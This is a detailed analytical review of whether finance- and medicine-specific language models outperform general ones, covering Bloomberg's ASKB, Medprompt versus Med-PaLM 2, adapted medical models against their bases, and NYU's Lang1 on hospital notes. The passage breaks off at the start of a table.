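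That system is ASKB, an assistant built into the Terminal, Bloomberg's data service, which costs about $30,000 a year per user. ASKB answers questions in ordinary language and can assemble research reports. Bloomberg's February 2026 announcement, reprinted in Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026), describes it as built with "multiple commercial and open weight LLMs". Edwards told Fortune (2026) that the mix also includes Bloomberg's own models, and that ASKB sends each query to the cheapest model that can handle it reliably. Anthropic is one of the outside suppliers. According to Barlow, Bloomberg uses some small in-house models where speed matters. Bloomberg announced in *Dernière évolution d'ASKB* (2026) that the assistant left its test phase in October.

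Bloomberg still trains models but no longer relies on one large model of its own. Its data now reaches general models mainly through retrieval. ASKB searches company documents, news and research from more than 800 providers, and cites its sources. Software can then check whether a number in a summary came from the cited passage, which would be much harder if the model had recalled the number from its weights.

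One of BloombergGPT's most promising uses has continued after the change of model. Wu and colleagues showed that, after three examples, BloombergGPT could turn a plain request such as "Tesla price" into a query in Bloomberg's specialised language. ASKB also writes queries in that language and shows them to the user.

Edwards told Fortune that data still sets Bloomberg apart and that evaluation is "make-or-break". Bloomberg took bond specialists, equity analysts and journalists away from their usual work to write tests and judge results. Barlow said the company tests new models against its internal targets as they appear. A company with good private tests can replace the underlying model and keep most of its investment. Bloomberg doesn't publish ASKB's accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether a finance-specific model in the same system would do better.

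### Tests of financial models in 2025 and 2026

Most large financial models since BloombergGPT have been adapted from general models, and their results depend heavily on the base model. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in financial documents. DianJin-R1-7B, a financial model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, beat its base model but had an F1 score of only 15.81%. Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size from the next generation, scored 39.99%. Fine-tuning added at most 15.81 points, DianJin's entire score, which is less than its gap of about 24 points to Qwen3-8B.

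An owner can also specialise the newer model. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) describes financial versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both did better than the general Qwen3 models of the same size on three financial benchmarks. The larger one scored 93.8 on a mathematics test, as good as or better than general reasoning models of its size, so specialising hadn't much weakened its mathematics. The developers ran these tests themselves, and they created one of the financial benchmarks, Finova.

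Cheaper fine-tuning methods also help. *FinLoRA* (2025) covers 46 rounds of such fine-tuning on 19 datasets and reports significant gains on financial tasks. But in *QuantEval* (2026), training a model on about 57,000 financial examples improved its quantitative reasoning and made it worse at recalling some facts. Human experts scored 89% on the reasoning questions and GPT-5 scored 55% at best, although general models have improved a good deal since then.

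*FinChain* (2025) compares five finance-tuned models with leading general ones across twelve areas of finance. The general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, performed fairly consistently across areas, while the finance-tuned models varied more. That consistency would matter to a bank that uses one model for many jobs.

Continued pretraining on raw financial text has given mixed results. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) reports training models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of US company filings, less than 3% of the amount of filings text in BloombergGPT's corpus. The models got better at predicting filings, and their loss on general text hardly changed. That suggests continued pretraining could have provided some of BloombergGPT's advantage on filings for far less money.

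But a steady average loss can hide failures on particular tasks. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) gives separate scores for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after continued pretraining on finance:

| Task | Before | After continued pretraining | Original model with a separate financial memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions from a financial analysts' exam | 22.7 | 32.3 | 39.3 |
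| Credit-risk task "Bigdata" | 30.6 | 55.0 | 30.8 |
| Credit-risk task "LendingClub" | 78.9 | 16.2 | 79.5 |

Continued pretraining improved the first two scores but made the third collapse. These tasks count only exact matches as correct, so some of the loss may come from answers in the wrong form. In the alternative shown in the last column, a second small model holds the financial knowledge and the original stays unchanged. This avoided the collapse but did not produce the gain on "Bigdata". The model is tiny, and a larger one might forget less. Even so, an owner who looked only at the average could miss a collapse in one score.

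Small financial encoders are still useful for finding documents, which is also a large part of what ASKB does. *FinBERT2* (2025) describes one pretrained on 32 billion tokens of financial text. The encoder beat other models at several financial search tasks, and it did better with 32 billion tokens than with 7.3 billion. The paper acknowledges that part of the lead may exist because the encoder was fine-tuned on the financial search data and its rivals weren't.

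## Medical questions: adapted models against their own base models

Researchers have compared many medical models with the general models they were built from. These comparisons are better evidence of what domain training adds than the comparison of BloombergGPT with GPT-4, which were too different to isolate its effect. They are relevant to a hospital that has to keep patient data on its own computers, because it needs an open-weight model and wants to know whether medical training improves it. A hospital that can send questions to an outside service wants to know whether the best medical model beats the best general one.

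### GPT-4 against Med-PaLM 2

The leading medical model in 2023 was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its large general model, PaLM 2, partly on training questions from medical benchmarks. Comparing Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 therefore gives no evidence about training from scratch.

The best-known benchmark was MedQA, whose test set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, and GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed worked examples in its prompt.

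Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested whether better prompting could close that gap without any further training. The team, mostly at Microsoft, called its method Medprompt. It has three steps:

1. *Similar examples.* Software turns every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test question it finds the five closest questions in the benchmark's training set and puts them in the prompt.
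2. *Self-written reasoning.* GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each training question in advance. If it reaches the wrong answer, the software throws that example away.
3. *Shuffled answers and a vote.* GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. This counters the model's tendency to favour certain positions in the list.

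With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA. Its error rate of 9.8% was 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's 13.5%. GPT-4 also matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on the other eight datasets, though by only 0.2 points on one of them.

The self-written reasoning helped most, adding 3.4 points on MedQA, while the examples and the voting added about 2.2 each. GPT-4's explanations worked better than those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9% against 83.8%, without voting). Medprompt helped about as much in accounting, law and other subjects as in medicine, so the method contains no medical knowledge.

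The prompts do contain medical knowledge, because step one depends on a large stock of medical questions with known answers. An owner without such a stock would benefit less from the method. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 did worse than Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine datasets, tied on one and led by 0.1 points on the other. This time the comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because Google reported the best of several prompting strategies for each dataset, and some of those strategies called the model 44 times per question.

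Nori and colleagues didn't apply Medprompt to Med-PaLM 2 or test plain PaLM 2. Their result shows that good prompting more than made up for Google's lead, which is useful to anyone choosing between the two products, but it doesn't show that Google's medical tuning was wasted. Nori's team thought fine-tuning and prompting might work well together.

### The best general and medical models since then

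Four newer tests compare leading general models with medical ones. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could choose the final diagnosis in difficult published cases, mostly from the New England Journal of Medicine, using the patient's history, scans, laboratory results and other evidence. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 12 questions about each of 20 photographed wounds, such as whether the patient needed a vascular operation.

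Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, wrote 1,000 questions about CT and MRI scans, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and tissue slides. Three quarters of the questions contain a trap, such as a false claim about the image. Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *PsychiatryBench*, drew 5,188 questions from psychiatry textbooks and casebooks.

| Test | Best general model | Best medical model |
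|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis, English cases (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5: 64.6% | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B: 38.7% |
| Wounds (Xue and colleagues) | ChatGPT: 72.5% | HuluMed: 40.0% |
| Questions with traps (Cao and Peng) | Qwen3-VL 8B: 72.9% | MedGemma 27B: 57.1% |
| Psychiatry (Fouda and colleagues) | GPT-5: 84.5% | MedGemma 27B: 78.5% |

The general models won all four comparisons, but ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-5 are closed, and HuatuoGPT-Vision has only 7 billion parameters. The third row is more useful to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own hardware, because the winner is a small open-weight model. But when Cao and Peng ranked the models in that row across 20 combinations of image and question type, they found no statistically significant difference between Qwen3-VL 8B and MedGemma 27B.

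MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open-weight Gemma 3, did well in psychiatry for its size. It scored 78.5%, within two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro and of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model more than twice MedGemma's size, scored 75.8%.

MedGemma's best result was in naming a patient's specific disorders, where its F1 was 0.69 and GPT-5's was 0.52. There is something odd about that figure. All 14 other models did better at assigning broad categories of disorder than at naming specific ones, and MedGemma alone did the reverse, with 0.55 on the categories. Someone may have swapped the two numbers. Even so, 0.55 would still be the highest F1 for specific disorders. (A Llama model graded the open-ended answers in the other tasks, so small differences in the averages don't mean much.)

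Chen and colleagues found another exception in cardiology and respiratory medicine, where three small medical models averaged 64.1%, compared with 60.0% for the closed general models and 46.2% for open general models ten times their size. They suggest that medical fine-tuning teaches models to link heart traces to what the heart is doing.

That could be right, but it's one specialty out of eight. The 398 English cases come to about 50 per specialty, so a lead of four points is about two cases per model. Cao and Peng's questions on heart traces also gave the opposite result, with MedGemma 4B getting 31% right and the general Qwen3-VL 4B getting 60%. But the same three medical models averaged under 35% over all the English cases, and the jump to 64%, which nobody has explained yet, is hard to put down to luck.

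### Twelve medical models and the models they came from

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of whether medical training helps a given model. It compares ten medical language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two medical vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with their own base models. Each pair differs only in the medical training. The base models included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Most developers had continued pretraining on PubMed papers, and some had added clinical guidelines, exam questions or conversations.

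Some of the tests, such as MedQA, measure medical knowledge. Eight others use questions about real clinical notes, such as whether a patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for. Eight more use medical images.

Language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so the team chose a prompt separately for each model and dataset. For prompts with three worked examples, they tried 11 layouts with each of 10 sets of examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on a separate set of questions.

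They then checked whether each difference could be due to chance. They drew 10,000 random samples of the test questions, with repeats allowed within each sample, and calculated the gap between the two models on each one. The medical model won only if the middle 95% of those gaps lay above zero. It lost if they lay below zero, and anything else was a tie.

| Test | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
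|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Images, no examples | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Images, three examples | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |

The medical models lost more often than they won in every row. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the same result for knowledge questions with seven of the language models.

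The fourth row is the most striking, but it rests on the least evidence. It covers only three datasets, because those with whole clinical notes left no room in the prompt for examples. With ten models, that makes 30 comparisons, of which the medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. Two of the datasets are about abbreviations, and the third tests whether a model can tell if one short statement about a patient follows from another.

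Some of the losses also have little to do with medicine. A model scored nothing if it rambled or repeated the list of options. When the team forced every model to choose an answer letter, the share of losses on knowledge questions with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, and the wins hardly changed. BioMedGPT-LM lost on all eight sets of clinical notes when it answered freely without examples, but won on half of them when it had to pick a letter. So medical training often damaged a model's ability to answer in the requested form, which is a real problem for users but easier to repair than lost knowledge.

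Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel and the first version of Med42 beat their base model, Llama 2 70B, on most of the clinical-note datasets and lost on none. But that Llama 2 had no training in following instructions, while both medical models had trained on conversations. When the prompt included three examples, Clinical-Camel did not beat Llama 2 on any of the three remaining datasets, so it had probably learned mostly how to answer questions. Med42 still won on two of the three, so its medical training may have helped.

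### How a shared prompt made medical training look better

These results contradict what the developers of many medical models had reported. Jeong and colleagues looked at how the nine projects behind the models had tested them. Three hadn't compared the medical model with its base, and none had tested for statistical significance.

Using the same prompt for both models can reverse a result. On one set of questions, the best layout for Clinical-Camel put asterisks around the word "Question", and the best for Llama 2 put hash marks in front of it. When each model had its own best prompt and three examples, Clinical-Camel won on none of 11 knowledge datasets and lost on four. When both models used Clinical-Camel's prompts, Clinical-Camel won on six and lost on none.

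Leaving out the significance test also inflates the number of wins. Two accuracies are almost never exactly equal, so ties are counted as wins or losses. For LLaVA-Med, one of the vision-language models, this alone raised the share of wins from 12.5% to 62.5%.

Both shortcuts together changed the overall picture. Without examples, the medical models' share of wins rose like this:

| Test | Separate prompts, significance tested | Medical model's prompt, raw scores |
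|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| Clinical notes | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Images | 6.3% | 62.5% |

On knowledge questions, that is the difference between 8 wins and 66 in 89 comparisons. This can happen without cheating, because a team that spends months on a medical model will naturally end up with prompts that suit it, and then run the base model on the same prompts because that seems fair.

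The stricter method has a weakness too. Several of the knowledge datasets have only 100 to 300 questions, and some of the image sets have 25. On tests that small, the method would usually count a true improvement of a few points as a tie. The many ties are therefore consistent with small benefits, but hardly with the large ones that developers had claimed.

### What remains after fine-tuning

Someone with labelled examples will normally fine-tune on them, so the team also used LoRA to fine-tune both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions.

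| Test after fine-tuning | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
| Images | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

Medical pretraining helped on knowledge questions, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and never hurt. Models made from Llama 3 tended to beat their base models less often than those made from the older Llama 2, as one would expect if newer general models already contain more medical knowledge.

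On clinical notes, nearly every medical model performed the same as its base model once both were fine-tuned, and all of the models did well. A hospital with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled notes would therefore have gained almost nothing by starting from one of these medical models.

The study covers only questions with fixed answers, so a medical model might still be better at writing discharge instructions or answering a patient's open-ended question. The team also didn't try full fine-tuning, which sometimes works better than LoRA. The most important limit is that these models were trained mostly on published papers, which look very little like doctors' hurried, abbreviated notes. The results are therefore good evidence against more training on PubMed, but weak evidence about training on hospital records.

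### Newer pairs give mixed results

Several later tests seem to confirm that medical training makes models worse, though most compare models less carefully. In the wound test, Gemma 3 answered 33.8% of the questions correctly, MedGemma 4B 25.8% and MedGemma 27B 17.5%.

The last of these scores is too low to measure medical judgement. Five of the 12 questions are yes-or-no and two others offer three choices, so someone guessing on those seven and getting the rest wrong would score about 26%. Xue and colleagues marked any hedged answer as wrong, and they report that MedGemma 27B often didn't answer directly. HuluMed, another medical model, beat Gemma 3 in the same test. The test covered only 20 patients, so none of these rankings is secure.

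The test with trap questions has larger gaps:

| Model | Type | Ordinary questions | False premise in the question | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | general | 64.8% | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | medical | 51.2% | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | general | 42.8% | 52.0% | 40.3% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | medical | 22.8% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | general, older | 55.6% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

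Cao and Peng conclude that medical fine-tuning can give an "illusion of progress", because a model may gain knowledge but become easier to mislead. MedGemma 4B almost always accepted false premises. But Qwen3-VL isn't MedGemma's base, and LLaVA-Med came from the first version of LLaVA, not LLaVA-1.5. Qwen2-VL 7B, a general model from an earlier generation, also missed most of the false premises. The medical models might have been just as easy to mislead before their medical training. Testing Gemma 3, MedGemma's base, on the same questions would show whether this is true of MedGemma.

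*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical version of the same model. On one task, picking the right definition of a medical term found in a patient's record, the general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

The other task was to decide whether a term counted as jargon in its context. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, a statistically significant gap, though random guessing would score 50%. In 367 of the 368 cases that only the general model got right, the medical model had called an ordinary term jargon. The medical model was also overconfident.

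Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal part of the two networks contributed to the answers. Mostly the same parts mattered in both, but a few that made the answer "jargon" more likely had more influence in the medical version. Reducing their influence closed the gap. In this pair, at least, medical training seems to have changed the model's tendency to give certain answers more than it changed its knowledge.

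The diagnosis test contains the best recent evidence in favour of medical training. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu both come from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and both beat it:

| Model | Type | Correct final diagnosis, English cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | general base | 33.9% |
| Lingshu 7B | adapted from it | 36.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | adapted from it | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | general, next generation | 40.2% |

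The gains amount to 12 and 19 extra cases out of 398. They are probably worth having, but the same company's next general model, which had no medical adaptation, did slightly better than either adapted model. Qwen3-8B also overtook a specialised version of Qwen2.5-7B in finance. A hospital that can also adapt the newer model might keep its advantage.

Chen and colleagues also found that these models most needed help interpreting images. When experts' written findings replaced the scans and slides, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a much larger gain than medical training had given it. The models were especially poor at using microscope images. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on a mixture that was half microscopy added 1.5 points, twice as much as an ordinary mixture of medical images. That is a difference of three cases, so it is only weak evidence about how to choose training data.

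### Continued pretraining on German medical text

Comparing a model only before and after training doesn't show how much training is enough. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight general Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, as they trained on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. Training on raw text can make a model worse at following instructions, so the team blended each adapted model's weights with those of the original.

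Multiple-choice questions measured the knowledge of 18 snapshots of each model. For open-ended questions, another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each snapshot's answer with the original model's and chose the better one.

The two measures improved at different speeds. The judge's preference reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while knowledge took 3.5 billion. When the judge scored separate qualities, clarity and helpfulness stopped improving early, but factual accuracy kept rising until the end. The choice of words also shifted early, which the team could measure without any judge. A partly trained model can therefore sound like a doctor before it knows what a doctor knows. (Only six models allowed a direct comparison of the two speeds, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance.)

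Pleasant-sounding answers are therefore a bad reason for a hospital to stop training a model or to put it into use. The results were less favorable on the team's test with scoring rules written by physicians than with the AI judge. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their base models on the physicians' test, and they were the two whose knowledge had improved most clearly.

Adaptation did help small models compete with bigger ones. Against an unadapted Qwen2.5 14B, the 7B model's preference score rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. A hospital without the hardware for the larger model could reasonably choose the adapted smaller one. The 3B model gained less, rising from 0.07 to 0.16 against the 7B. The team found no serious forgetting on general tests.

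Gains per unit of computation fell steeply as model size increased. Measured by the judge's preferences, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gained about 12 times as much per unit as the 7B model. The largest model in the study, Qwen3 8B, ended slightly below its original on that measure. Doll's group suggests that continued pretraining alone is unlikely to be the best method where facts matter most, and recommends adding retrieval from trusted medical sources.

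No doctors judged the answers, and all eight models belong to one family. German is also a favourable case for adaptation, because general models have probably been trained on much less medical text in German than in English.

### What the base model has already read

Jeong and colleagues attribute their results to overlap in the training data. Public collections that developers commonly use to pretrain general models, such as the Pile, already include PubMed, so continued pretraining on PubMed mostly repeats papers the model has seen. Medical abstracts were still new to BERT. The small transfer gap that Barnett found for mathematics papers also fits this explanation.

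Exam questions are a harder problem, because a model that has already seen them will look better than it is. Nori and colleagues had checked GPT-4 for memorised questions and found no sign of them, but they admit that such a check can't prove there were none. It is more reassuring that GPT-4 did about as well on licensing questions from behind a paywall. Nori and colleagues also set aside 20% of each dataset until they had finished designing Medprompt, and GPT-4 scored 91.3% on that part and 90.6% on the rest. The similar scores rule out prompts that happened to suit particular questions, but they don't show what GPT-4 had read in pretraining.

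Leaked test questions could favour either GPT-4 or Med-PaLM 2, depending on what data each company had collected. A medical model and its own base share the same earlier pretraining, so a leak there helps both and leaves the medical training less to add. If the questions are in the medical training data instead, only the medical model benefits. Jeong's team left Med42 out of the knowledge tests because its developers had trained it on the benchmarks' own training questions.

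Translating a test doesn't solve this. Doll and colleagues used German versions of English questions and point out that a model can carry a memorised answer from one language to another.

Testing models on new material is a better way to check whether leaked questions explain their scores. Xue's wound photographs came from patients at a collaborating hospital, so no model is likely to have seen them in training. ChatGPT and Claude still finished far ahead of every medical model, so leaked questions can't be the whole reason that large general models do well in medicine.

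In *CareMedEval dataset*, Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025) tested general and biomedical models on 534 questions from French medical exams in which students read a research paper and look for weaknesses in its design or statistics. The official answers to the past national exams weren't public, so a general practitioner helped work them out. No model got more than half of the questions exactly right. The scoring is strict, because a question has 2.6 correct options on average and a model has to find all of them. But the low scores suggest that training on more medical papers doesn't by itself teach a model to criticise them.

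## Hospital records: a model trained from scratch on clinical notes

Lang1 was trained on private hospital notes, whereas the medical models that disappointed Jeong and colleagues were trained mostly on published papers. Lang1 is the main recent case of a language model trained from scratch beating fine-tuned general models.

Jiang and colleagues built Lang1 at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, in versions with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The clinical training data comes from 180 million notes that staff wrote about 11.7 million patients between 2003 and 2023. These notes make up 11% of the corpus, and the rest is web text. But the team sampled equally from the two parts, so about half of the text that Lang1 trained on was clinical. The 1-billion-parameter version, Lang1-1B, trained on 314.5 billion tokens, or about two passes over the notes and a quarter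 of a pass over the web text.

That run took about 30 days on 64 GPUs and cost roughly $180,000 at Amazon's prices. A more efficient run might cost much less, because by the six-operations rule each GPU averaged only about 12 trillion operations a second, compared with 102 trillion for Bloomberg's older GPUs.

### Five predictions and how to score them

The team also built a benchmark, ReMedE, from 668,331 notes. It covers five things that affect how a hospital runs:

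- whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge
- whether the patient will die during the stay
- how long the stay will last, in four ranges
- how much chronic illness the patient has, on a standard index
- whether the insurer will refuse the claim

The model reads a note and picks an answer from a list. The main tests use notes from 2024, which are newer than anything in the pretraining data.

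Accuracy is a poor measure for such tasks. Fewer than 2% of patients die in hospital, so a model that always predicts survival would be right more than 98% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how well a model ranks patients by risk.

In an example with five patients, two came back within 30 days. A model gave those two risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and gave the other three 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who came back with one who didn't. The patient who came back has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give about 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. For tasks with more than two answers, the team compares each answer with all the others and averages the results.

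A model can have a high AUROC but low accuracy. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, asked a general model, Qwen3-8B, whether cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. With one wording of the question, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, although only 16% died, and its accuracy was 47%. Its AUROC was 83%, which means it ranked the patients well by risk, but its threshold for predicting death was far too low.

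AUROC is limited too, because it doesn't show how many alarms would be false. Suppose a model predicts 90% of deaths and wrongly flags 10% of survivors. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 18 die, it would raise about 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

### Prompting general models

Without fine-tuning, every model did poorly on four of the five tasks, with AUROCs between 36.6% and 71.7%. The exception was predicting death, where the general model DeepSeek-R1 reached 94.2% from a prompt alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the warning signs of death also appear in published case reports, which general models were trained on.

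The test put GPT-4o, which averaged 59.5%, at a slight disadvantage. The team couldn't see the model's probabilities, so for most tasks they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. That gives only eleven possible risk scores, and the resulting ties usually lower the AUROC.

Lang1 did no better than the general models at this stage. Its reading comprehension improved throughout pretraining, but its predictions stayed near chance. Learning to continue a discharge note evidently doesn't teach a model to predict which patients will be readmitted, so it needs to train on notes labelled with what happened to each patient afterwards.

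Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedi*, found a similar divide on records from a Boston hospital. They balanced their readmission data so that half the patients returned within 15 days. Most prompted models got about 50% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 62.8%. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, an existing medical model, got 69.2% after plain fine-tuning.

The ReMedi method has the same model write its reasoning before each prediction. When a prediction is wrong, the team gives the model the true outcome and has it try again to write reasoning that leads to that outcome. The team then trains the model on the successful attempts and trains it to favor them over the failed ones. This raised accuracy to 90.5%, and repeating the process raised it to 91.5%.

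Many of the prompted models predicted a return for nearly everyone, so they may have ranked patients better than 50% accuracy suggests, as Qwen3-8B did. The final ReMedi models correctly classified every patient who did not return. This is hard to believe, because Lang1 has an AUROC of only 77% on the task even with far more labels, so something in the dataset may reveal the answer. The study supports fine-tuning, but it started from an already adapted model, so it offers no evidence about training from scratch.

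### How large Lang1's lead is

Jiang and colleagues' headline result is that fine-tuned Lang1-1B scored 3.64 to 6.75 points higher than fine-tuned general models up to 70 times larger. The two general models they fine-tuned for the main comparison were Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size as Lang1-1B and had trained on nine trillion tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had also trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

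The scores for the two small models, each fine-tuned on one task at a time, show a smaller lead:

| AUROC (%) | Llama 3.2 1B before fine-tuning | Lang1-1B before | Llama 3.2 1B after | Lang1-1B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 56 | 48 | 72 | 77 |
| Death in hospital | 62 | 56 | 95 | 96 |
| Length of stay | 49 | 55 | 73 | 77 |
| Chronic illness | 52 | 54 | 88 | 90 |
| Insurance denial | 38 | 43 | 85 | 87 |
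| **Average** | 51 | 51 | 83 | 85 |

Lang1 leads here by just under three points on average, which is still a good result for a model trained on about a thirtieth as many tokens as Llama.

The headline range fits the 70-billion-parameter model better. In the revised paper of March 2026, Jiang and colleagues report an average of 80.5% for that model, below the small Llama's 83%. A general model 70 times larger should not do worse, and the tuning method is the likely reason it did. The team updated all the weights of the small models but didn't have enough memory to do the same for the large one, so they used LoRA and adapted only two parts of each attention layer. The factor of 70 is therefore weak evidence of what a large general model can do.

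The revision also lists Llama 3.2 1B at 72.4%, nearly 13 points behind Lang1. That figure appears to come from fine-tuning Llama on all five tasks at once, which lowered Llama's score by 10.4 points and Lang1's by only 0.4. A hospital that wants one model for all five tasks therefore has a good reason to prefer Lang1, but Lang1's advantage is much smaller if the hospital is willing to keep five separate models.

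All of the fine-tuned models read only the first 512 tokens of each note. The discharge summaries in Zhan and colleagues' study were typically 2,500 to 3,500 tokens long, so this limit hides any advantage that a larger model has with long documents. Jiang and colleagues found that reading whole notes didn't significantly change the scores of prompted models. But those models mostly scored badly anyway, and a fine-tuned model might make better use of the rest of the note.

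### Moving to a hospital in Boston

The team then tested both small models on intensive-care records from Beth Israel hospital in Boston. They fine-tuned each model on either New York labels or Boston labels.

| AUROC in Boston (%) | Llama, New York labels | Lang1, New York labels | Llama, Boston labels | Lang1, Boston labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 60.8 | 66.4 | 58.3 | 67.7 |
| Death in hospital | 83.1 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 85.5 |
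| Length of stay | 61.6 | 65.2 | 55.2 | 64.8 |

Lang1 scored about the same with labels from New York or Boston, so what it learned in New York carried over. Its readmission score was ten points lower in Boston than in New York, but using Boston labels barely raised it, which suggests that readmission is harder to predict for the Boston patients.

Llama did worse with Boston's labels than with New York's. Boston had about 42,000 labelled notes for readmission, compared with 362,000 in New York. When the team cut the New York set to the same size, Llama's score fell to about the same level as with Boston's labels. With Boston's labels, Lang1 led Llama by eight to ten points on all three tasks, a much larger lead than in New York. Pretraining on clinical notes, even another hospital's, seems to help most when a hospital has few labels.

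### Private notes, labels or a fresh start

Lang1's scores could come from the private notes, the large number of labels or starting with random weights. Lang1 uses Llama 2's tokenizer, so a medical vocabulary can't explain its lead.

Most of the performance on readmission comes from the labels. The team also fine-tuned a network with random initial weights on the 362,000 readmission notes. Fully pretrained Lang1 beat it by only 4.71 points in the revised paper, or 7.03 in the original, so the network without pretraining must have reached about 70 to 72%. Llama, which was pretrained on nine trillion tokens of mostly general text, reached 72%, so its pretraining added at most two points. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern in code, where general pretraining helped less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

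Most of Lang1's lead over other pretrained models comes from the private notes. Versions of Lang1 trained on notes alone did about as well as those also trained on web text. Medical papers were a poor substitute for the notes. Lang1 outperformed Bio-Medical-Llama, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with continued pretraining on biomedical text, at every number of labels tested, and led by 17.9 points with only 100 labelled notes.

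Model size mattered little. Lang1-7B was barely better than Lang1-1B, and Lang1's average is only slightly higher than that of NYUTron, a BERT-style encoder with 109 million parameters that the same group had trained on NYU notes. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, the 2023 paper that introduced NYUTron, reports AUROCs of 78.7 to 94.9% for it on the same five tasks, although on older test data.

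The decision to train from scratch is harder to judge. The original paper doesn't compare Lang1 with the right alternative, a strong general model with continued pretraining on the same NYU notes. The revision reports that continued pretraining from an open-weight model is cheaper but stops improving earlier, and that the benefit of general starting weights depends on the task. This gives some support to training from scratch for a hospital that can pay for a full run. It doesn't show how a much stronger base model would do, and Code Llama's results suggest that better-trained base models transfer more.

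Other hospital data suggest that continued pretraining can improve predictions by about as much as Lang1's average lead over Llama. *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (2024) describes training existing language models further on raw clinical notes. In a test on a second health system, this raised AUROC by up to 0.4 points for predicting discharge within 12 hours and by up to 3 points for predicting death. The tasks and models differ from NYU's, so the match may be a coincidence.

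Jiang and colleagues also favor in-house models because they keep patient data inside the hospital. That is a good reason to avoid an outside service, but not to train from scratch, since an open-weight general model can also run on the hospital's own computers. Privacy matters more because it limits the data that developers of general models can collect. NYU can't publish its notes, so no outside developer can train a general model on them, however much computing power it has.

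It also limits sharing between hospitals. A model may memorise patient details from its training notes. A team at the University of Florida trained models with billions of parameters on such notes and did not release them. A hospital in Boston that could benefit from Lang1 might be unable to get it.

### Clinical and general models at equal computation

The debate over clinical models is older than Lang1. In 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared 12 models on three tasks: deciding whether a doctor's statement follows from a note, answering questions about radiology reports, and finding follow-up instructions in discharge summaries. The comparison includes groups of models with the same number of parameters and similar training computation.

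| Model | Parameters | Main training text | Operations | Statements (accuracy) | Radiology (F1) | Follow-up (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
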